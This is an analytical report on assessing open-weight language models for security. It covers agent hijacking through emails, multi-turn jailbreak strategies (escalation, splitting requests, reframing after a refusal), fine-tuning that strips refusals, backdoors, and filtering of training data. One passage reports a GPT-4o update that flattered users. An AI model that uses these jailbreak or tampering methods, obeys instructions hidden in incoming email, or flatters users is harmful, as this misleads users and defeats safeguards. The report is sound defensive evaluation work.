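CAISI got a different result when it asked for similar work without stating a malicious purpose. It used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, in which the model receives a browser component with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Each task allows up to 300 messages, and CAISI counted how many messages a model completed before it or its safeguards stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. Compliance is not always wrong, because security staff do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, but an attacker can leave the malicious purpose out of the request.

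For a hospital, this matters most when combined with hijacking, because a stranger who takes over an agent through an email could use the same skills inside the hospital's network.

The refusal rates are rough because the test used only 30 requests. If a model complied with three of them, its measured compliance rate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 27%. CAISI also doesn't mention a separate development set for choosing the jailbreak, though it mentions one for the hijacking attacks. If it chose and scored the jailbreaks on the same 30 requests, the compliance rate for the best one would be somewhat too high.

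CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the tests used only prompts. Anyone with the weights can also modify their own copy to remove the refusals, as the next section explains.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

CAISI's 30 computer requests were single messages, but an attacker can also work towards a goal over several messages. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for the technology company Cisco on eight open-weight models, including an earlier one from Z.ai. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They also held conversations, averaging five to ten turns, that drew on 96 malicious aims and five strategies. The strategies included starting with harmless questions and escalating, splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and reframing a request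 after a refusal.

| Model | Attack success, one prompt | Attack success, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average rose from 13% to 64%. Chang and colleagues report a two- to tenfold increase, but their figures range from 1.7 times (Gemma) to 8.5 times (Phi-4). They attribute the increase to the models' inability to maintain their defences over a long exchange.

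Extra attempts could account for much of the higher success rate in conversations. If an attacker had eight independent tries at GLM-4.5-Air, each succeeding at the single-prompt rate of 7.4%, at least one would succeed 46% of the time, close to the 48% Cisco measured. The same calculation gives 66% for Qwen3-32B, well below the measured 86%, so conversation itself seems to help the attacker against that model. For Gemma it gives 74%, nearly three times the measured rate. The single prompts and conversations also had different sets of aims, which makes them harder to compare directly.

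Gemma's low rate may reflect its small size rather than good safety training, which is the explanation Chang and colleagues suggest. With only one billion weights, the model may often have lost track of the conversation or produced nothing that counted as achieving the aim. Comparing it with a larger Gemma model would help to separate the two explanations.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the attacker's messages and judged whether they had worked. A better model might have written more successful attacks, but it might also have rejected some that GPT-3.5 Turbo counted as successes. Chang and colleagues warn of false positives and negatives but don't report checking the model's judgments against human ones.

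The number of conversations is also unclear. The study gives a total of 499 across all models, or about 62 per model. Yet it reports a success rate of 94.78% for one strategy against one model, which would require at least 115 conversations. The rates may be based on something other than whole conversations. Cisco also sells the testing product it used, and states in a disclaimer that the findings are meant partly to highlight the value of professional security products.

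Even so, the study exposes a gap in the evidence on GLM-5.2. A model that refuses most single requests may still comply over the course of a conversation, and CAISI's figures don't show whether GLM-5.2 does. This gap matters more for a chatbot that talks to patients than for a triage classifier that reads each message once, though a sender who can resubmit the same complaint could still make eight attempts against the classifier.

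### A comparison of deployed systems

American closed models did better than GLM-5.2 at resisting adapted hijacking attacks and at refusing biological questions. In the security and misuse tests, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus as the public receives them, with outer safeguards switched on where the developer had configured any. These safeguards include classifiers that can block a dangerous exchange even if the model would have answered. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and the other open-weight models as they would run if someone hosted them without adding safeguards. The results therefore do not show that the closed models' weights are safer.

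This is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between the two products as supplied, but it does not show how much of the difference is due to the models and how much to the filters. A hospital could put its own filter in front of GLM-5.2, and CAISI's tests don't cover that combination. The hospital would have to run the hijacking and misuse tests on its complete system, and measure how often the filter blocks legitimate messages about topics such as infections or overdoses.

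For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. All the models kept the refusals trained into their weights. The closed models' high scores for building exploits therefore come from versions without the outer safeguards, while their low rates of harmful compliance come from the safeguarded versions, the only ones ordinary customers get.

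CAISI ran the GLM-5.2 weights locally. It warns that tests through Z.ai's own service, or through another company that hosts the model, could produce different results, especially for security. A ministry that rents GLM-5.2 from a host therefore can't assume that the assessment applies to the service it uses.

### Public and private coding tests

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, is especially exposed because its 489 problems come from 12 public software projects, and the programmers' fixes are online too. If a model can solve 60% of such problems unaided and also remembers the fixes for a random 40% of the full set, it will score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40, or 76%. An outsider will see only the total, not the 16 percentage points added by remembered fixes.

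CAISI built PortBench to avoid this. The model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result. CAISI has not published the tasks. The scores below come from the GLM-5.2 assessment and from an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published in May.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
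| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6 by about 4 points on the public test and 18 on the private one, a pattern that would result if its training data contained questions from the public test. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI cites PortBench as evidence against that ranking.

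The pattern doesn't prove contamination, as the row for GPT-5.4 mini shows. This small OpenAI model scores almost the same as GLM-5.2 on both tests. It may also have seen the public answers, since OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data either. But the pattern may instead arise because PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones more clearly, or because rewriting a whole program needs skills that fixing one fault does not. The 34-point drop in GLM-5.2's score doesn't itself measure contamination, because the two tests set different tasks.

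A better test would use new problems from the same 12 projects, written after Z.ai finished collecting its training data. If GLM-5.2 did much worse on these than on equally difficult old problems, the likely reason would be that it had memorized fixes for the old ones. An auditor with access to the training data could search it for those fixes directly.

Because PortBench is private, outsiders can't check it for errors, although CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so Z.ai never saw the tasks, but it sent them to cloud services to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models. In principle, a company that kept those requests and trained on them could contaminate its own later models.

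Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suspected Z.ai of training GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the researchers were right, some of GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking might come from those models, but this is speculation without the training records.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and the next GLM

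CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 look very different from its results for DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

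The 12-fold ratio is useful only with the underlying rates. If the American agents followed the attacker 0.5% of the time, DeepSeek's would do so 6% of the time, but if the American rate was 5%, DeepSeek's would be 60%. A hospital would treat a 6% rate quite differently from a 60% rate.

Nine months later, public attacks failed completely against GLM-5.2. The two assessments used different reference models, so they can't measure how much Chinese models had improved, but they do show that a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it.

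Results for one version may not hold for the next. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI's September 17 assessment found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and their comparison is between an open-weight model on its own and a closed model with its protections on.

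CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was moderately robust to public jailbreaks. The contrast with that finding may reflect a weaker model, a harder test or both. Either way, a hospital that upgrades from GLM-5.2 should run its security tests again.

The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July, with an error margin of 0.9 points. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) listed GLM-5.2 at 24%. The difference is small but well outside the margin, which covers chance variation between runs and not changes in the test set-up. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, scored 32%, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

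### Politics and missing tests

The US government presented the DeepSeek evaluation in openly political terms. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford called the report a "political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data.

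Hartford is right about the framing, but the objection about backdoors doesn't apply to the main security findings. An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email is dangerous even if its developer is honest. NIST also did not allege a backdoor in its summary of the evaluation.

A government that wants its own industry to win could still bias the results by choosing favourable benchmarks. CAISI says in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. That evaluation placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented this as a growing gap. On hacking skill alone, UK AISI found the gap between open and closed models narrowing, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

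The GLM-5.2 assessment is some evidence against a simple bias, since it reports strengths that an agency trying to discredit Chinese models would have had reason to play down. But even with advance commitment, CAISI still decided which safeguards to switch on, which attacks to include and which models to compare. HijackEval and the misuse tests are also private, so outsiders can't rerun them. Publishing the number of scenarios and the result for each attacker task would address part of this criticism without revealing the attacks.

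For a ministry, the largest omission in the GLM-5.2 assessment is the lack of any test for backdoors or other hidden malicious behaviour. The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is responsible for assessing foreign systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. HijackEval would reveal a backdoor only by chance. The model described in the first section, which marks certain diplomatic papers as unimportant, could pass every test in the assessment.

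## OpenAI's gpt-oss release: testing a model that others can modify

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, and the developer can't take it back. The developer of a closed model can still replace it if testing missed a problem, as OpenAI did in 2025. On April 25, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company's automated tests and a small user trial had looked good before the launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

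OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or to cause harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger model at more than 3 million a month. OpenAI could stop offering the files, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that this only slows a model's spread.

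Because people can modify gpt-oss, a test of the released version covers only one of the models they may run. In one of OpenAI's tests, which asked for long answers about biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI fine-tuned it, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That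 cost is comparable to the attacker's budget, so the attacker mainly lacks OpenAI's expertise and data.

Further training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering its general benchmark scores. The team then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles that require breaking into a program to find a hidden string.

OpenAI wanted to know whether either version reached "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Nobody can test that directly, so the team used stand-in tests and compared the scores with those of human experts and other models. The main closed model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below "High". The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528,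 Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (strong individual) or 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below |

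The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. In the model card, which covers the final release instead of a near-final version, o3 is ahead on practical knowledge too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

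The hacking version improved on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error and scored three points below o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack unaided. The paper reports some success when models received hints, while the model card reports none. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

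OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models had not reached "High" in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. The study found that the release would add little to what existing open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those existing models. Doing so would probably have raised their scores, so the comparison was stricter for gpt-oss.

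Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that when each release is compared with what is already available, a series of small increases can add up to a dangerous level of capability. If each new model scores two points above the best existing one, ten releases add 20 points, though no single increase looks large. Releases therefore also need a fixed limit on the score.

### What the outside reviewers could check

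OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data on finding errors in lab procedures and created a new test from procedures that are not online.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's own table lists eight. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions but did, at OpenAI's request, remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the paper.

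The review was also narrow. METR checked the experiment's design rather than auditing gpt-oss, and the test transcripts it initially received came from a fine-tuned version of a different model, o4-mini. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days.

METR's main unresolved concern was the definition of "High". OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. The choice of threshold could change the verdict. On the test of practical knowledge, the fine-tuned model passes if the bar is a strong individual expert but fails if it is the experts' consensus. The comparison with o3 doesn't resolve this concern, because METR describes o3 as close to the "High" threshold and above the expert baseline on three of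 four earlier biology tests. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how far either model is from OpenAI's threshold.

### What one team's worst case can prove

Suppose A is the set of all modifications an attacker could afford, T is the smaller set that the testers tried, and C(a) is the model's capability after modification a. Then

max C(a) over T ≤ max C(a) over A.

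The testers' worst case is therefore a lower bound on the real one. To justify a release, the developer also has to argue that the modifications it didn't try would not make the model much more dangerous than the ones it did.

OpenAI's argument is reasonable for the attacker it imagined. Few outsiders have better training tools, and when the team tried other ways to improve the hacking version, none added more than four percentage points. But Wallace and colleagues list several things that might have raised the scores, including more varied training data, better software around the model, and further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The study also left out better-funded organisations. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The argument also becomes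 weaker over time, because attackers can use newer tools on weights that have already been released.

Developers who test their own protections also tend to be optimistic. In a review that Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, cite, Casper and colleagues found that research on tamper-resistant models often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other teams attack the same kinds of protection, the best last only several hundred. (A step is one update of the weights.)

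Hossain and colleagues built a common test to make such claims comparable. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, using 40 settings for each pairing of model and method. They measured harmful compliance on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. For one Qwen model, the settings that produced the highest harm score without this rule also cut its general knowledge score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may agree to harmful requests without giving much useful help.

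Each of the 21 models had a harm score above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Smaller experiments with models of 32 and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size did not protect them. Five of the 21 had special defences. The most effective, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model answered only about 18% of the general questions correctly before tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended one.

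The test did not include gpt-oss, but OpenAI's own result of near-zero refusals fits the pattern. A developer who publishes weights should assume that determined attackers can remove the refusals, so any remaining protection has to come from limits on the model's knowledge or abilities.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design but differed in their data, so the team could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter.

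The filter worked in up to two stages. A program first looked for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the documents with little computation. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, could then review the rest and keep the harmless ones. The review took 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. The stronger version of the filter skipped this review and discarded every document with two or more listed terms.

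O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original set just by picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss of general knowledge.

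The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training. But the attack took only 17 hours on two chips, or about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very many. They think good data would be a larger obstacle for an attacker, since the collection they used and its related test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The attacker OpenAI imagined could afford both the data and the computing time.

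Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues placed a paper's abstract containing the answer before the question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a second defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of a forbidden topic, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

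Filtering also doesn't seem to work well for behaviour such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up a general tendency almost anywhere in its training data. If they are right, filtering that data will not make a hospital's agent ignore instructions in a stranger's email.

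Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of neighbouring biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, though all the models tested were far smaller than gpt-oss.

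The model also scored around chance on two medical exams. This was intended, but it should concern hospitals, because a filter meant to block dangerous biology could also remove useful knowledge about infections. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their general-knowledge test because those subjects overlap with the filtered ones. A hospital should therefore test a filtered model separately on infectious diseases, but it may not know the model is filtered unless the developer discloses this.

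### Why filtering seemed to do nothing in gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, reusing filters from GPT-4o that target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. It also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To see whether the cut had any effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without the cut. They trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests, and the two then scored about the same on biology.

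This is weak evidence against filtering, because halving a dataset is very different from removing it. If a model's biology score rises by five points with every tenfold increase in biology text, halving the text would lower the score by 5 × log₁₀ 2, or about 1.5 points. Some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error of several points, so a drop that small would be undetectable on them.

The comparison also lacked a proper control, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many ways. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained matching models with and without filtering. The gpt-oss comparison tested the effect of the halving, not of the hazard filters, which o4-mini may also have had. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend on how developers do it, and add that model cards often omit how much data was removed.

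Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology data, since halving the data made so little difference, but they did not test this. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of biological models, cites one case in which training on the excluded data improved some of the restricted abilities. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody knows how much protection the filter had provided.

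### When the hospital modifies the model

An organisation can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The filtered models still lacked knowledge of the missing subject, since the text did not cover it.

Hossain and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. One Llama 3 model's harm score averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The 0.35 comes from the most damaging settings they tried, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes would probably do less damage. The hospital still can't assume that the original model's test results apply to the fine-tuned model.

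To find out, the hospital can send the same harmful requests to both versions and count how many responses change between refusal and answer. Suppose 12 requests that the original refused now get an answer, and two that it answered are now refused. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. The same comparison works for hijacking attempts and reworded triage messages.

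Compression, which stores each weight less precisely, can change answers too. In the toy triage classifier from the section on changed wording, "not responding since midday" has a total of −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. This gives it a 0.57 probability of being urgent, so it goes in the urgent queue. If the hospital rounds every weight to the nearest 0.5, the total becomes −1.0 + 1.0 + 0 = 0, and the probability drops to 0.50, on the line between the queues. The total for "unresponsive since noon" rises from 1.7 to 2.0, so a test made up of clear cases would miss the problem.

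Rounding errors partly cancel out across a large model's billions of weights, so the effect can be small. Its size depends on the model and the method, so the hospital has to measure it. OpenAI made this easier with gpt-oss by storing most of the weights in about four bits during the later stages of training. The larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip as supplied, so a hospital with that hardware does not need to compress it further.

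The software around the model also affects its security. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by where they come from, with the system prompt at the top and the output of tools at the bottom. If a hospital's software inserts an incoming email as though the user had written it, instructions hidden in the email get a higher rank than OpenAI intended. The agent would then be easier to hijack, even with the same weights that OpenAI tested.

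### Checking files and fixing flaws

The hash check from earlier sections shows only that the hospital's copy is the published file. A digital signature also shows who published it, which helps if an attacker has replaced both the file and the hash on a download page. Zingg and colleagues list both as checks that any user of a transparent model can make. But a model that its developer poisoned passes both. (Whether the weights came from the data the developer describes is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

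Fine-tuning complicates the check. If the hospital changes the weights directly, the hash no longer matches the developer's, so the hospital has to record a new hash and attach its test results to it. If it uses LoRA and keeps the added matrices in a separate file, the original file's hash still matches even though the model behaves differently. The record should therefore cover every file that affects the output, including the system prompt and the template that arranges messages for the model.

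A model download can also contain code that attacks the computer. Some older model files use Python's pickle format, which can run code as soon as a program loads the file. Some models also come with their own Python programs, which users have to run to use the model. Malicious code in either could steal patient records before the model answers any questions, and tests of the model's answers would not reveal it. The safetensors format avoids the danger of pickle files because it stores only numbers and descriptions of them. Staff can review the Python programs that come with a model and first run them on an isolated machine without patient data.

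Repairing a flaw in a language model is difficult, as the first section explained, and so is getting the repair to users. A developer may publish a corrected version, but it usually doesn't know who is running the old one and can't make them switch. The hospital also has to test the corrected version as a new model, including any fine-tuning it has to repeat.

The hospital therefore has to do for itself what OpenAI did for ChatGPT users in April 2025. It needs a record of where each version runs, a tested fallback, which may be the old manual procedure, and someone to follow the developer's announcements. It can change the system prompt within hours, as OpenAI did, while it prepares a replacement. But OpenAI noticed the problem within days because it could monitor so many conversations. If a flaw affects one message in 10,000 and the hospital receives 200 a day, the flaw will appear about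 once every 50 days, and staff may mistake the first few cases for ordinary errors.

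## Apertus and OLMo: what published training data lets an auditor check

The developers of Apertus and OLMo publish their training data, so an auditor can search it for a test question or a patient's name. Nobody outside the companies that developed GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss can inspect the training data for those models, and the hash of a model file doesn't show what the developer trained the model on.

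Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released version 1.5, with 8 or 70 billion weights, on July 24, 2026. CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents in-house, and that EPFL researchers have built medical models on it. OLMo comes from Ai2, an American non-profit. Ai2 released Olmo 3, with 7 or 32 billion weights, in November 2025 and added five small models, with up to 2.7 billion weights, on November 30, 2026 (*Introducing Olmicro*).

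*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists what the Swiss team released: the weights, intermediate versions (checkpoints), the code for preparing data and training, the fine-tuning examples, and a public spreadsheet with the version and licence of every dataset. Ai2 publishes much the same for Olmo 3, plus its training logs, according to *Olmo 3*, an Interconnects newsletter post by a member of the team.

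Some details are still missing. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that reused OLMo's main pretraining mix, counted 6.35 trillion tokens. About 76% of the mix is web pages, 14% scientific PDFs and 7% code. Duplicate passages in the web pages are marked for removal, but the release includes no instructions for applying the marks. They affect 14.3% of documents but only 1.6% of the text. The SwaFlow team ignored them, so its corpus differs from the one Ai2 trained on. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, some datasets ran out near the end of a training stage, and the actual mixture drifted from the planned one.

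### Text that other models wrote

Generated text leaves a larger gap. The Apertus fine-tuning data contains 3.7 million text examples. For mathematics and instruction following, Xu and colleagues had four other models write out step-by-step reasoning: Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and MiniMax-M2.7. Anyone can download these models, but their developers don't publish the training data. An auditor can therefore read every generated example but can't find out why the model wrote it that way.

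Generated text can contain visible traces of the model that produced it. Some examples in one dataset included the name of EuroLLM, the model used to write them, so the Swiss team used other models to rewrite the answers. Apertus 1.5 still sometimes produces answers that name another company as its developer. Xu and colleagues suspect that the cause is generated text on the web pages used for pretraining.

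The team could explain more precisely why the pretrained model occasionally produced instructions for writing image captions. They found fragments of such instructions in a public caption dataset, left over from the prompt used to generate the captions. If the training data had been undisclosed, an outsider would have seen only the strange output.

### How OLMoTrace searches a corpus

In its announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data". The main tool for this is OLMoTrace, which links a model's answer to matching passages among trillions of training tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

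Reading the whole corpus for each answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Suppose the corpus consists of eight words, "aspirin may treat headache aspirin may treat fever". The sorted list begins:

1. aspirin may treat fever
2. aspirin may treat headache aspirin may treat fever
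3. fever

If a model writes "aspirin may treat stroke", that text belongs between the second and third entries. One of those two entries must contain the longest match, so the tool checks only them and finds a match of three words. Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so a corpus of six trillion tokens takes about 43 steps.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the rest of OLMoTrace's procedure. The tool searches from every token that starts a word, trims matches that would cut a word in half, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches included "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The tool then ranks the documents that contain the matches.

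OLMoTrace could work very well against the backdoored agent that Hu and colleagues built. An auditor who had seen the agent issue the planted command once could find all the poisoned documents with one search. It would help much less with the gibberish backdoor, because the auditor would have to search for the trigger and so would need to suspect it already.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code snippets with renamed variables. It measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r, where r is the true source's place in the results. OLMoTrace beat the rival method on seven-token snippets but scored 30 to 45 points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Every renamed variable interrupts the match. If a 30-token snippet has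 a new name at every sixth token, only five-token matches remain, and thousands of programs may contain them. A false medical claim that the model has paraphrased would be just as hard to trace.

A match also doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Dion's date of birth is on thousands of pages, and the model would probably get it right without any one of them. Methods such as *TRAK* (2023) are designed to find the training examples that made a model produce a statement. In one test, researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts, pick facts it gets right only afterwards, and check whether the method retrieves abstracts stating those facts. This test is indirect, since an abstract can state a fact without being the reason the model learned it. The direct test is to retrain the model without the document, which is practical only for small models or short training stages.

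### Test questions and personal data

Benchmark contamination is easier to search for, because the auditor already has the test questions. Xu and colleagues searched their fine-tuning data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) shared with any of 595 benchmarks. In one multilingual dataset they flagged 9,114 examples, read 100 of them, and judged about 71% to be translated test questions. Because the sample was small, the number of translated test questions among the flagged examples could be anywhere from about 5,700 to 7,300. In another dataset, almost everything they removed was unrelated to any test. The method produces many false alarms and could still miss a thoroughly reworded question.

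The published list also shows that Apertus's fine-tuning data includes 156,355 examples from MedMCQA, the Indian exam questions that appeared in the section on medical models. The team searched them for test questions, but a model trained on so many questions of the same kind may still score higher than its general medical knowledge would justify. If a hospital compares Apertus with a model whose data is undisclosed, it won't know whether that model was also trained on similar questions.

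The Apertus pipeline removes identifying details from text and excludes pages from sites whose owners block crawlers, including pages collected before the block. A hospital can search the remaining data for its patients' names, but so can anyone else, and Zingg and colleagues note that automatic removal misses some identifying details.

Anyone who finds their own data in the training data can ask for it to be deleted, but this doesn't change weights already downloaded. The model's download page, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, says the project provides no output filter. Instead, the project aims to update its data filters after such requests and release new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to switch to the new weights every six months. A hospital that follows this advice has to repeat its security tests just as often.

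### The comparison with open-source software

People often argue that open models are more secure for the same reasons as open-source software. The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone can read the source code.
2. The code shows how the program behaves, so enough readers will find its flaws.
3. Anyone can rebuild the program from the code and check that it matches the copy they run.
4. Developers can fix a flaw quickly, and users will install the fix.

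If all four premises hold, users need little trust in the developer. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first Swiss model, likewise says that its transparency "enables audits at every step". But Zingg and colleagues argue that each premise is much weaker for language models.

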